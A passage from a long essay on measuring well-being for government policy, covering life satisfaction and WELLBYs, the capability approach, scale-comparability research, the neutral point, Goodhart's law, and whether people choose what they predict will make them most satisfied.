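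Using life satisfaction doesn't avoid the problem. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that compares charities by their effect on well-being, argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) that equating well-being with life satisfaction has the same implications as what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the global desire theory. This theory counts only a person's desires about her life as a whole, or about some large part of it. If well-being were instead the number of desires she fulfils, she could improve her life by acquiring lots of desires that are easy to fulfil. A person who rates her satisfaction at 8 out of 10 seems to be judging her life against global desires.

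The Happier Lives Institute also argues that the life satisfaction theory is the only one on which you decide for yourself what makes your life go well. A hedonist counts your pleasure even if you think pleasure is worthless. This is attractive, but the institute still concludes that the theory is implausible. Rawls's example of a man who wants above all to count blades of grass illustrates the problem. If he spends his days counting and is completely satisfied, the theory implies that nobody has a better life. A government that maximises WELLBYs has therefore taken a side in the philosophical dispute, unless it treats life satisfaction only as evidence of something else.

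### What people are able to do

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look at what people are able to do and be. Sen calls something a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, a functioning. Her capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. In an example from Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, a woman has a gallon of petrol. She can use it to drive thirty miles, or to keep warm for three hours, or to get two dollars' worth of food. If she can also divide it up, she can have any combination of m miles, h hours of warmth and f dollars' worth of food for which

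m/30 + h/3 + f/2 ≤ 1

For instance, she could drive fifteen miles and keep warm for an hour and a half. A neighbour with the same gallon but no car has a smaller capability set, so two people with equal resources can have unequal capabilities.

Sen cares about the options people turn down as well as the ones they take. A fasting man and a starving man may be equally hungry, but the fasting man could eat. Sen also distrusts satisfaction as a guide to how well people are doing. People who have no hope of a better life often adjust their desires to what they can get and "train themselves to take pleasure in small mercies." A survey may then record a badly deprived person as satisfied.

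Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. Sen has declined to fix a list, partly because the functionings that matter depend on the purpose. Someone studying famine needs only a few basic ones, while someone studying poverty in a rich country may need to ask whether people can travel to work or appear in public without shame. The list also has to change as societies do. He also thinks citizens should choose the capabilities and their weights through public discussion, which would have little point if a theorist had already fixed them.

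This may frustrate an official with a budget, since without weights she has no total to maximise. But a range of weights is sometimes enough to judge a policy, as it was for the one that affected Ann and Ben. Suppose a new clinic raises a district's health score by 3, but the street closures it requires lower the mobility score by 1. If citizens agree only that a point of health is worth at least half a point of mobility, the clinic is an improvement, because its health gain is worth at least 1.5 points of mobility. If they agree only that it is worth at least a quarter of a point, the gain could be worth as little as 0.75 points, so the official can't tell whether the clinic is an improvement. The capability approach therefore gives her a partial ranking, and how many policies she can compare depends on how far citizens agree on the weights.

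### Scanlon's three roles

Scanlon thinks philosophers have asked too much of the concept of well-being. They commonly suppose that a single notion of it plays three roles:

1. It guides a rational person's own decisions, at least when only she is concerned.
2. It is what a benefactor, such as a friend or parent, has reason to promote.
3. It is the basis on which a person's interests count in moral argument.

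Utilitarians rely on this picture especially heavily, because they think morality requires us to be something like impartial benefactors to everyone.

Scanlon starts from a person's own decisions and reaches a different answer from Layard, who kept asking why health and freedom matter until he reached how people feel. Scanlon can say that he listens to music because he enjoys it. He could truthfully add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life, but that would be a strange thing to say, because the enjoyment was already reason enough. Similarly, someone who studies pure mathematics may have a better life for it, but the work is worthwhile because it is a serious attempt to understand deep questions. Scanlon concludes that well-being is an "inclusive good", made up of things that are worth having for their own sake.

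People also seldom need to know exactly what counts as part of their own well-being. A mother who helps her son through university does not have to work out how much of the benefit is hers. The concept is more useful to a benefactor, who wants to do what is good for someone else, but even she may care about other things. Scanlon thinks you may have reason to help a friend become a labour organiser if he has good reason to do it, even though he will be worse off as a result.

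In arguments about justice, people use measures that already reflect a view of what society owes its members. Rawls compares people by their income and wealth, their powers and liberties, and the social bases of their self-respect. Two people can be equal in all of these even though one has a much happier life, because Rawls includes only what he thinks social institutions are responsible for providing. Scanlon makes a similar point about Sen's capability sets. He also points out that what is good for people depends on their aims, which a government making rules for millions cannot know in advance. The government can promote people's success in their aims, whatever they are, or particular opportunities that nearly everyone has reason to want. Scanlon considers this a moral choice.

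A supporter of the single objective can accept much of this. Governments act on behalf of other people, and Scanlon agrees that well-being matters more from that position than in running one's own life. A treasury could adopt life satisfaction as its official measure without assuming that anyone lives by it. But it would have to defend the measure as a fair way to treat citizens, and pointing out that everyone wants their life to go well would not be enough. Scanlon allows for the moral claim that only well-being ultimately matters when we judge institutions. He thinks we should assess that claim on its own merits, and his argument does not refute it.

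### Does the right concept depend on the context?

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, argues that the word "well-being" refers to different things in different settings. She and Polly Mitchell distinguish two views that are both called pluralism. A constitutive pluralist thinks that well-being has several components, none of which reduces to the others. Fletcher's list is an example of this view, which most philosophers hold in some sense. A conceptual pluralist thinks that there are several concepts of well-being, and that the right one depends on whose well-being is being assessed, by whom and why.

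Mitchell and Alexandrova defend conceptual pluralism by comparing a nurse who looks after dying patients with an urban planner. The planner may need to know whether residents can get to parks, public services and sports facilities. It would be absurd for the nurse to ask her patients about these, and the answers would not give her a fuller picture of how they are doing. Both are concerned with how people are faring, but that idea is too general for either of them to know what to look for. Each needs a more specific concept, and there is no reason to expect the two concepts to be the same.

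If this is right, a measure that works in one setting may fail in another. Mitchell and Alexandrova give the example of EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health economists often use to calculate QALYs. There is evidence that it measures quality of life less well in people with mental disorders than in people with physical ones. An authority that used it to compare a mental health service with a surgical ward might therefore undervalue the mental health service.

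They worry that researchers are settling on one measure anyway. Many economists who study happiness try to estimate an equation like this one:

Wᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Wᵢₜ is the well-being that person i reports at time t, xᵢₜ stands for facts about her such as income and employment, β is how much each fact matters, α is a constant, and εᵢₜ covers everything else, including errors. Governments can use β to predict what a policy will do. W is usually life satisfaction. Mitchell and Alexandrova suspect that it is chosen more for convenience than for validity, since a single question fits easily into a large survey. They do not want economists to abandon the equation, but they think relying on it alone would miss much of what interviews and fieldwork can show.

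Fletcher replies that the nurse and the planner are looking at different aspects of one thing, just as a cardiologist and an optician run different tests without there being two concepts of health. Hersch agrees that most officials can manage with a local concept of well-being, because a health minister, for example, need not compare hospitals with schools. But he argues that whoever sets the national budget does have to compare them, and needs a concept of overall well-being to do so.

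Mitchell and Alexandrova can accept this, because they allow general concepts for particular purposes, and setting a budget could be such a purpose. But the treasury would then have to translate the nurse's and the planner's reports into its own terms, and could lose something that matters on the ward. Contextualism therefore leaves room for the treasury to maximise one measure of well-being when it sets the budget, but it gives the nurse no reason to use that measure in her own work.

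### Letting citizens decide

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius think that governments should promote what citizens count as their own well-being. They argue that a policy meant to benefit someone should be justifiable to her in terms she accepts. A government that respects people therefore may not impose any theory of well-being on them, including desire theories. It should promote pleasure for citizens who are hedonists and excellence for those who agree with Aristotle. Haybron and Tiberius call this pragmatic subjectivism. It is pragmatic because they make no claim about what well-being really is, and they accept that following it will sometimes fail to give people what is good for them.

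They think policy should promote personal welfare values, their term for a person's more settled views about what makes her own life go well. They do not want governments to satisfy every preference, since many are fleeting or concern other people. A woman may care deeply about ending a famine abroad without thinking that her own life would be better for it. Ending the famine would then be one of her values, but not a personal welfare value.

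Hersch doubts that pragmatic subjectivism avoids the need for a theory of well-being. Haybron and Tiberius point out that nearly everyone values health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, and that all the main theories support these too. But in that case, Hersch says, a government could use any of the theories and get the same result. Pragmatic subjectivism would be useful where the theories disagree, but to apply it there, officials need a way to tell personal welfare values from other values. They also need a reason to think that people are mostly right about what is good for them, and it is hard to see how they could check this without some idea of what is good for people.

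He raises a similar objection against the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, judge them competently and aim at their own good. One could also defend surveys by listing the conditions under which they are reliable. If choices and surveys both meet their conditions but support different policies, officials need some other basis for deciding which to follow.

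Hersch's criticism works well against the claim that people are usually right about their own good, but less well against the argument from respect, because a government can have reason to defer to citizens who are wrong. For example, we let adults refuse medical treatment without checking that refusal is good for them. But a government that defers to people for this reason is no longer simply trying to maximise well-being.

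Pragmatic subjectivism also makes it difficult to add up well-being. If a policy gives a hedonist more pleasure but deprives an Aristotelian of a chance to develop her talents, we can't tell from their own values whether the total has risen. Life satisfaction surveys seem to solve this by letting each person apply her own standards and answer on the same scale. But Mitchell and Alexandrova object that a survey gives people no chance to explain those standards, or to reject the idea that life is something to rate like a product. Whether different people's answers on the scale are comparable is a separate question. Researchers can also involve citizens in designing the measure, which gives citizens more say than a single question does.

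### How much disagreement is left in policy?

Hersch thinks the dispute matters less to governments than to philosophers, for three reasons. First, liberal governments leave large parts of life alone, so they don't need to settle every disagreement about what is good for someone. For example, a woman may want to buy her husband a birthday present even though choosing it makes her miserable. A desire theorist and a hedonist will disagree about whether buying it is good for her, but a government doesn't need to know which of them is right. Second, governments make policy for groups, so unusual individuals rarely affect the result. Starving people far outnumber affluent people who fast, so a food programme can ignore the difference between them. Third, many of the cases that divide philosophers, such as Nozick's machine, never come up in practice.

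This narrows the disagreement, but Hersch offers the national parks as a case where it remains. His point about groups also has limits. Mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out when some people seem better off than they are and others seem worse off. But if deprived people adjust their expectations in the way Sen describes, the mistakes all make them seem better off than they are. Hersch replies that this would rarely make a deprived group look better off than a privileged one.

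That may be true, but maximising a total requires knowing how large the gains are, not only which group is worse off. Suppose a programme would raise the well-being of some women from 3 to 6. Because they have come to expect so little, they report 5 before the programme and 6 after. Another programme with the same cost and number of beneficiaries would raise a privileged group from 7 to 9, and they report this accurately. The survey correctly shows that the women are worse off, but it shows a gain of 1 for them and 2 for the privileged group. The women's real gain is 3, so the government would fund the wrong programme.

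### A compromise definition

Since policy can't avoid theory, Hersch proposes a definition of well-being that draws on all the main theories. He compares the task to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. Amy likes basketball because she loves ball games, Ben likes tennis because there is no physical contact, and Casey likes relay races because she prefers team sports. Volleyball suits all three because it is a ball game played in teams without physical contact.

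Hersch looks for the central commitment of each theory of well-being. Hedonists hold that nothing affects your well-being unless you experience it, and desire theorists that you must in some sense approve of it. He finds objective list theories harder to pin down because they have so little in common, but he settles on the requirement that what is good for you must really happen. He combines these to define well-being for policy purposes as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences of real things that the person approves of. He claims only that this is a reasonable basis for policy, not that it is what well-being is.

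In the example of the park, the road and the tax cut, the definition probably favours the road. The residents would sleep better, notice the improvement and presumably approve of it. The tax cut counts only through what people do with the money, and most residents would benefit little from the park.

Each side still has to give something up. Suppose a scientist's work leads to a cure, but she never finds out. On Hersch's definition, this does nothing for her well-being. He finds that reasonable, but many desire and objective list theorists will not. A hedonist has to accept that pleasure based on a false belief counts for nothing. The requirement of approval is also awkward to apply to children, because we usually think some things are good for them whether or not they approve. The friends with the television can put up with volleyball for an evening, but it is less clear that people should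 accept a definition that leaves out much of what they think matters when a whole budget depends on it.

Hersch admits that no existing measure fits his definition. He suspects that the most promising measure would be an index with a separate score for each requirement, but the scores would then have to be combined somehow. Someone in Nozick's machine might score 10 for experience, 10 for approval and 0 for reality. The average is 6.7, although the experiences are worth nothing on Hersch's definition. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest would correctly give 0, but these two rules can rank policies differently. If one policy leaves people with scores of 9, 3 and 3 and another leaves them with 4, 4 and 4, multiplying ranks the first higher, by 81 to 64, while taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 4 to 3. Even people who accept the compromise would need a further argument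 about which rule to use.

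## Can answers on a well-being scale be added up?

A government that adopts life satisfaction as its measure has to work with answers from 0 to 10, given by people who weren't told how much satisfaction a point stands for. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a report from the Happier Lives Institute, lists what has to be true before the answers can be added up. Satisfaction has to come in amounts, each step on the scale has to stand for the same amount, and people have to use the scale in the same way as each other and from one year to the next. The first condition is either true or false, but the others can be nearly true, and then the size of the errors matters. To compare saving lives with improving them, the government also needs to know the neutral point on the scale, where life is neither good nor bad.

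### Unequal steps

Suppose the two people in group A both answer 6, while the two in group B answer 3 and 8. Group A has the higher average, by 6 to 5.5. Now suppose that each point on the scale is worth twice the one below it, so that 3 is worth 2³ = 8, 6 is worth 64 and 8 is worth 256. Group B now has the higher average, by 132 to 64. Both scorings put the answers in the same order, so if the scale is only ordinal, neither result is more correct than the other.

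Group B's happier member is ahead of group A by the distance from 6 to 8, and its less happy member is behind by the distance from 3 to 6. Group B therefore has the higher average whenever the two steps from 6 to 8 add up to more than the three steps from 3 to 6.

Some comparisons don't depend on the distances. If group B had answered 3 and 6, group A would have the higher average on any scale that keeps the answers in order. A group has the higher average on every such scale if, wherever we draw a line across the scale, it has at least as many members above the line as the other group, and has more for at least one line. The original example fails this test. Everyone in group A is above 5, compared with half of group B, but half of group B is above 7 and nobody in group A is.

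Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that real data are unlikely ever to give a secure ranking of two groups by average happiness. In the surveys they study, people choose between a few categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each category covers a range of feelings, so researchers must assume how people are spread out within it. They often assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bond and Lang show that even under this assumption, the ranking is secure only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups.

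To see why, take a group whose happiness X is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and stretch the top of the scale by replacing X with e^(cX), where c is a positive number. The order of the answers stays the same, and the group's average becomes

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The average now depends on σ as well as μ, so a more varied group can rank above one with a higher mean. Suppose one group has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With c = 1, the averages are about 665 (e^6.5) and 1,808 (e^7.5). The ranking reverses for any c above one third. If the group with the higher mean is also the more varied one, −e^(−cX) reverses the ranking instead, because it stretches the bottom of the scale. Neither transformation reverses the ranking if the standard deviations are equal.

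Bond and Lang report that three famous findings depend on whether happiness is distributed normally or log-normally, with a long upper tail. These concern whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods, made people happier; whether men have become happier relative to women; and whether Easterlin was right that growth has not made people happier. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examine nine results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and find that none holds without an assumption about the distribution. Fabian et al. (2024) show that in most applications the assumptions of ordered probit are closely related to those of ordinary regression, even though this popular technique seems to avoid treating the answers as equally spaced numbers.

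### How unequal are the steps?

Bond and Lang show what could be true if we knew nothing about how people use the scale, but their critics reply that we know quite a lot about it.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction scores predict what people go on to do. They used yearly surveys of about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved house, separated, left the job or went into hospital the next year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, such as income, employment and number of children. Most of the margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score explained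 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. The largest proportional gap was for leaving a job in Britain, at 4.4% against 2.0%.

People who gave lower scores were more likely to leave, and in most of the graphs the probability of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. A straight line implies equal steps only if each extra unit of dissatisfaction raises the probability of leaving by the same amount, and we have no independent way to check that. The scores were also for particular parts of life, whereas a government would be adding up scores for life as a whole.

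Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people directly about the steps. In April 2026 they had 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States rate their life satisfaction and then arrange the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, so that the gaps showed how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The numbers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. For each person, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole line.

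After the researchers excluded people who failed the checks and corrected for low effort, the average was about 0.17. Around 36% of people said they meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. People may not be good at describing how they use a scale, so the researchers compared this result with those from other methods. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which produced a figure of about 0.14.

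The doubling scale scores 0.51 on this measure, so hardly anyone uses the scale that way. But group B already equals group A at a score of about 0.05, which is a smaller departure from equal steps than the average person's. At that score, each step between 3 and 6 is worth about 0.82 points and each step between 6 and 8 about 1.22.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. If any scale that preserves the order is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to make people happier now seems to make them less happy. If the steps can be only about as unequal as the survey suggests, 25% can change sign, and most of these estimates were already weak. A plausible scale could reverse almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The problem also arises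 outside research on well-being. In the top five economics journals, some scale could reverse 41% of estimates about well-being, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

So Bond and Lang are right that the data alone don't settle the matter, but only a very odd use of the scale would overturn most well-established findings about what makes people better or worse off. This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to maximise a total, because she has to know the size of the effects as well as their direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that the sizes are much less secure. In American data on 1.2 million people, the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed is about $226,000 a year if the steps on the scale are equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if they are unequal in plausible ways.

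Much smaller departures from equal steps can reverse a close decision. Counting from a neutral point of 1, the flood barrier yielded 4,200 WELLBYs and the mental health service 4,000. Suppose that the patients all start at 4, the residents all start at 7, and the step from 4 to 5 is worth 1.1 points while every other step is worth 1. The service then yields 4,400 WELLBYs. The barrier yields only 4,230, a smaller gain that arises because the well-being of the people it saves from drowning is counted from 1 and so includes the larger step. The service now ranks above the barrier, although the scale scores only about 0.01 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure.

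Some economists think the spacing of the steps is partly an ethical question. At a workshop in March 2026, Miles Kimball argued that if people understand the scale as it is, we can ask them how much they care about inequality on it (The Unjournal, *Workshop Summary*, 2026). A prioritarian could then give more weight to the lower steps, as the square root does. This is a reasonable way to choose a social welfare function, but it doesn't show whether a patient who moves from 4 to 5 has gained as much as a resident who moves from 7 to 8, which a prioritarian needs to know too.

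### Do people use the scale in the same way?

Even if everyone's steps are equal, one person's 7 may be another person's 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure these differences with calibration questions, which are meant to have the same true answer for everyone. Some questions are visual, such as rating how dark a grey circle is from 0 to 100. Others are vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that people rate as if it were their own. If one person rates a circle 60 and another rates the same circle 75, they are probably using the scale differently.

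The researchers put 18 of these questions to 3,358 American online workers, along with questions about their lives. They found that two numbers describe a person's use of the scale fairly well. The shifter, α, is how far the person's answers are above or below other people's, and the stretcher, β, is how much of the scale the person uses. Leaving out random error, someone in a situation that people would on average rate at w gives the answer

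r = 60 + α + β(w − 60)

The 60 is there because people's answers spread apart around that point. Suppose two people are in a situation that would get an average rating of 80. One has a shifter of 8 and a stretcher of 1, and answers 88. The other has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 0.5, and answers 70. Differences of this size are common. The standard deviation of the shifter was about 8 points, and 95% of people had a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6.

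Subtracting a person's earlier answer from a later one removes the shifter but not the stretcher, so shifters do little harm when a government adds up gains. If Ann's stretcher is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5, an improvement worth 10 points on the average person's scale raises Ann's answer by 15 and Ben's by 5. A government that adds up the answers then counts Ann three times as much as Ben, although the purpose of adding was to count everyone equally. Over a large population this may not matter much, if people with large stretchers are no more likely than others to benefit from a particular policy. Age, income, education and similar characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in stretchers and 7% of the variation in shifters, which suggests that the differences between large groups are modest.

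Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for the whole sample rather than each person's answer, because with so few calibration questions the estimates for individuals are too noisy. To check the method, they had people rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also give it in feet and inches. If the ratings reflected height perfectly, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

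The correction made little difference to how life satisfaction varies with factors such as income and marriage. It mattered more for anxiety, and a great deal for inequality. The variance of well-being across the sample fell by more than half. About four fifths of that fall came from removing random error, and the rest from correcting for differences in how people use the scale. A prioritarian who relied on the raw answers would therefore greatly overestimate how unequal well-being is.

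Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the method for The Unjournal, points out a trade-off. Everyone sees much the same circle, but people may not rate their lives the way they rate circles. Vignettes about life satisfaction are closer to the real question, but a poor person and a rich person may imagine the missing details differently. In the original survey, people's average answers about their own lives correlated at only 0.12 with their average answers to the visual questions, and at 0.39 with their answers to the vignettes. The higher figure could mean that vignettes capture more of how people use the scale, or that people fill in the gaps with their own circumstances.

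New results from a representative American panel of about 10,000 people were also presented at the Unjournal's workshop. Correcting for differences in how people use the scale, which ran from 0 to 100, raised the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction from 3.65 to 5.93 and the estimated harm of unemployment from 5.83 to 7.21. Kimball said the correction made the money value of unemployment five times as large, but on these estimates the extra income that would make up for unemployment falls from about 3.9 to about 2.4 times a person's existing income. Either way, a government that uses well-being data to put prices on things could get quite different prices depending on whether it makes the correction.

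People can also use the scale differently in ways that shifters and stretchers don't capture. Some simplify it by using only a few of the numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. He also finds that the habit has led researchers to underestimate how much both contribute to life satisfaction. If people with less schooling more often turn an 8 into a 10, they will look more satisfied than they are.

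Adding up gains also requires each person to use the scale consistently over time. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifters did. Random changes in shifters average out in a large trial. A more serious problem arises if the policy itself changes how people answer. A course of therapy might teach patients to expect less of life, or to notice how bad things had been, and either could alter what they mean by a 6. Kaiser told the workshop that "we know nothing about interventions" in this respect, since the existing work compares people who have not received any particular treatment. He recommends including calibration questions in trials and says two vignettes would be enough to apply the method. If the treated patients' ratings of the same vignettes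 changed and the control group's did not, researchers would know that part of the apparent benefit was a change in how patients used the scale.

### Where is zero?

The neutral point affected the flood barrier's total but not the mental health service's, because it cancels out when a policy only raises people's scores. Ignoring discounting and the grief of other people, the value of saving someone is

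(W − N) × years

where W is the person's life satisfaction in the years gained and N is the neutral point. With a neutral point of 2, each person saved from drowning gains (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 5, the gain is only 60.

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates from surveys, most of them small or unpublished. Six are shown here, with the value each implies for those thirty years at 7.

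| What people were asked | Respondents | Neutral point | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what point life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 193 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 | 172 |
| To trade length of life against its quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 | 150 |
| To compare policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 | 138 |
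| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 in the UK | 5.30 | 51 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for an extra year of life | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 | 29 |

The highest estimate of the neutral point is nearly seven times the lowest. The flood barrier comes out ahead of the mental health service only if the neutral point is below about 1.7, and only two of the eight estimates are that low. Frijters and Krekel use a figure of 2, which comes from the survey of 75 people. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, partly because the study isn't publicly available. The average of all eight estimates is 2.82, but averaging them makes sense only if the questions are about the same thing. They probably aren't, because people give much higher answers when asked about satisfaction than when asked about death.

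A larger survey would not be enough to locate the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One option is 5, the middle of the scale, because someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied seems to have a neutral level of well-being. But many people score below 5, and this choice implies that saving their lives makes things worse. Setting the neutral point at 0 avoids this, but then no life on the scale could be bad, even one of constant agony. A number in between avoids both results, but Dupret and Plant admit that any particular one is hard to justify in theory.

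Where the neutral point lies may depend on what well-being is. For a hedonist, it is where pleasant and unpleasant experiences balance, which could be 5 on a scale of happiness. On the life satisfaction theory, it may be up to each person to say when their own life is worth continuing, just as it is up to them to say what makes it go well. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two theories could agree, if people who rate their satisfaction at 2 tend to be about as happy as they are unhappy. But if people set their own neutral points, two people with the same score could gain different amounts from another year of life, and a government would have to decide whether to treat them differently. At a minimum, it can recalculate its results with several neutral points, as Dupret and Plant recommend, and say when the ranking changes.

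### When the measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure which has tracked an objective well may stop doing so once a government makes it a target. Kimball's blog post *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* applies this to life satisfaction. The post includes a passage, cut from a reply to Frijters and colleagues, in which Kimball, Benjamin, Kristen Cooper and Ori Heffetz argue that the problem can arise without any dishonesty. If life satisfaction gives too little weight to something people care about, a government that tries to raise it will spend too little on that thing.

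Suppose £1 million spent on income support improves people's lives by 1,000 units, of which the survey picks up 600. The same money spent on parks improves their lives by 800 units, all of which the survey picks up. While the government ignores the survey, spending on both may rise as the country gets richer, raising measured and actual well-being together. Once the survey becomes the target, the government moves £1 million from income support to parks, which raises measured well-being by 200 units and lowers actual well-being by 200.

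This depends on whether life satisfaction gives things the wrong weights. Kimball and his co-authors think that it undervalues income, because in a survey of hypothetical choices people were more likely to choose a higher income than to expect it to make them more satisfied. They consider it an open question whether its weights are wrong in general. National income may well overvalue income by more than life satisfaction undervalues it, so the argument is not a reason to keep national income as the target.

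A target can also change the answers. A clinic whose funding depends on its patients' life satisfaction has an incentive to ask them on a good day, and grateful patients may want to help. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, told the workshop that he worries about people giving higher scores to please the researchers. Officials could also choose a convenient question. According to Heffetz, asking people about the past week instead of their whole life can change the estimated effect of a programme, sometimes by a factor of ten.

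On the other side, Kaiser and Oswald found that people's answers can predict their behaviour across decades of surveys in three countries. That counts against the idea that passing influences easily sway the numbers, but these were general research surveys and didn't test what happens when money depends on the answers. The risk that people will slant their answers is probably small in a national survey run by a statistics office, where no respondent can noticeably affect the result or has much to gain from trying. It is greater when the organisation that delivers a programme also collects the scores. To check for this, Kimball suggests asking about something objective, such as weight, both on a 0-to-100 scale and in ordinary units, and adding calibration questions. If a programme raised people's ratings by more than the objective change and their use of the scale could explain, they might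 be trying to please.

Such checks would help with inflated answers but would not correct the wrong weights, because people can answer a well-run survey honestly and still give scores that leave out part of what matters to them. Kimball and his co-authors write that to be certain a target cannot backfire, a government would have to know that the measure cannot rise while well-being falls.

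## Do people choose whatever raises their measured well-being?

A government that maximises life satisfaction gives people what they want for themselves only if the survey question covers everything they want for themselves. If it does, people who want the best life for themselves should choose the option they expect to make them most satisfied. Researchers can test this by asking people which of two options would make them more satisfied and which one they would choose.

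### Sleep or money

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people imagined choosing between two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said which job would give them a happier or more satisfying life, and also which one they would choose.

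Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of their own well-being 83% of the time. The mismatches were usually in the same direction. Among students who expected the jobs to affect their happiness differently, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, while the reverse was true of only 1%. The figures were 12% and 1% among people surveyed in the waiting room, and 7% and 1% among those surveyed by telephone. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as living near friends, people favoured money more when they chose than when they predicted their well-being. As a check, the researchers asked students to imagine choosing between a free apple and a free orange, where little besides enjoyment is at stake. Only 5% gave conflicting answers, in no particular direction.

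Conflicts were more common in decisions that could shape a career. Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to choose between a fascinating summer internship that would not advance their careers and a boring one that would help them get a job. 35% expected to be happier in the interesting internship but would take the boring one, and 3% did the reverse. Some students predicted their happiness in the next few minutes and others predicted their happiness with life as a whole, but across the scenarios conflicts were equally common in both groups.

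The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own expected happiness was by far the best predictor of what they chose, explaining 38% of the variation. Adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%, with sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status contributing most. For the internships, however, adding them raised the share explained from 24% to 37%. In the waiting room, life satisfaction conflicted with 11% of choices, compared with 17% for either of two questions about happiness.

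These results are fairly encouraging for using life satisfaction as a rough guide, but the 83% partly reflects how much happiness people had to give up in each scenario. Some of the Denver patients imagined being an artist choosing between $40,000 a year with posthumous fame and a higher income with no lasting influence. The researchers varied the higher income. At any one income, about 12% of people gave conflicting answers, but 22% did so for at least one income. Someone whose answers match in one scenario may therefore still be willing to give up some happiness for other things.

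Real choices show a similar pattern. *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, a comment by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) on Frijters and colleagues' *A happy choice*, describes a survey of 561 students from 23 American medical schools. The students had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join, which was a very important decision for them. They also predicted how happy and satisfied they would be in their top programmes, and rated features such as prestige and career prospects.

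The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much of one feature the students would give up for another, then made the same estimates from predicted happiness and life satisfaction. The two sets of estimates typically differed by 60% or more. For example, if the rankings imply that a point of prestige is worth one point of career prospects, predicted satisfaction might imply that it is worth 1.6. A government that weighs goals using satisfaction data could therefore make trade-offs that well-informed people would reject for themselves.

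### Satisfied or healthy?

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, told people how happy they would be instead of asking them to predict it. About 13,000 people in Britain and the United States chose between imaginary lives. In an article of the same name for LSE Business Review, Dolan gives an example. In one life, you feel satisfied but don't have enough money to get by. In the other, you have enough money to get by but don't feel satisfied. The researchers described well-being in three ways, as life satisfaction, happiness or feeling that what you do is worthwhile, and set each against five other goods. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, give the British results, with ranges that cover the three descriptions:

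| Well-being set against | Share choosing the life high in well-being |
|---|---|
| Health | 29–43% |
| Income | 57–67% |
| Family | 59–69% |
| Education | 62–72% |
| Career | 71–82% |

Most people preferred well-being to everything except health. But the descriptions already included how satisfied or happy people would be, so if they valued the other goods only as a means to well-being, nearly everyone should have chosen the life high in well-being every time. At least a third chose income instead. People gave similar answers when the researchers asked which life was better rather than which they would choose, so weakness of will probably doesn't explain the result. The choices were between extremes, though, so we can't infer from them how much satisfaction people would give up for a slightly higher income.

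### Mistakes or other values?

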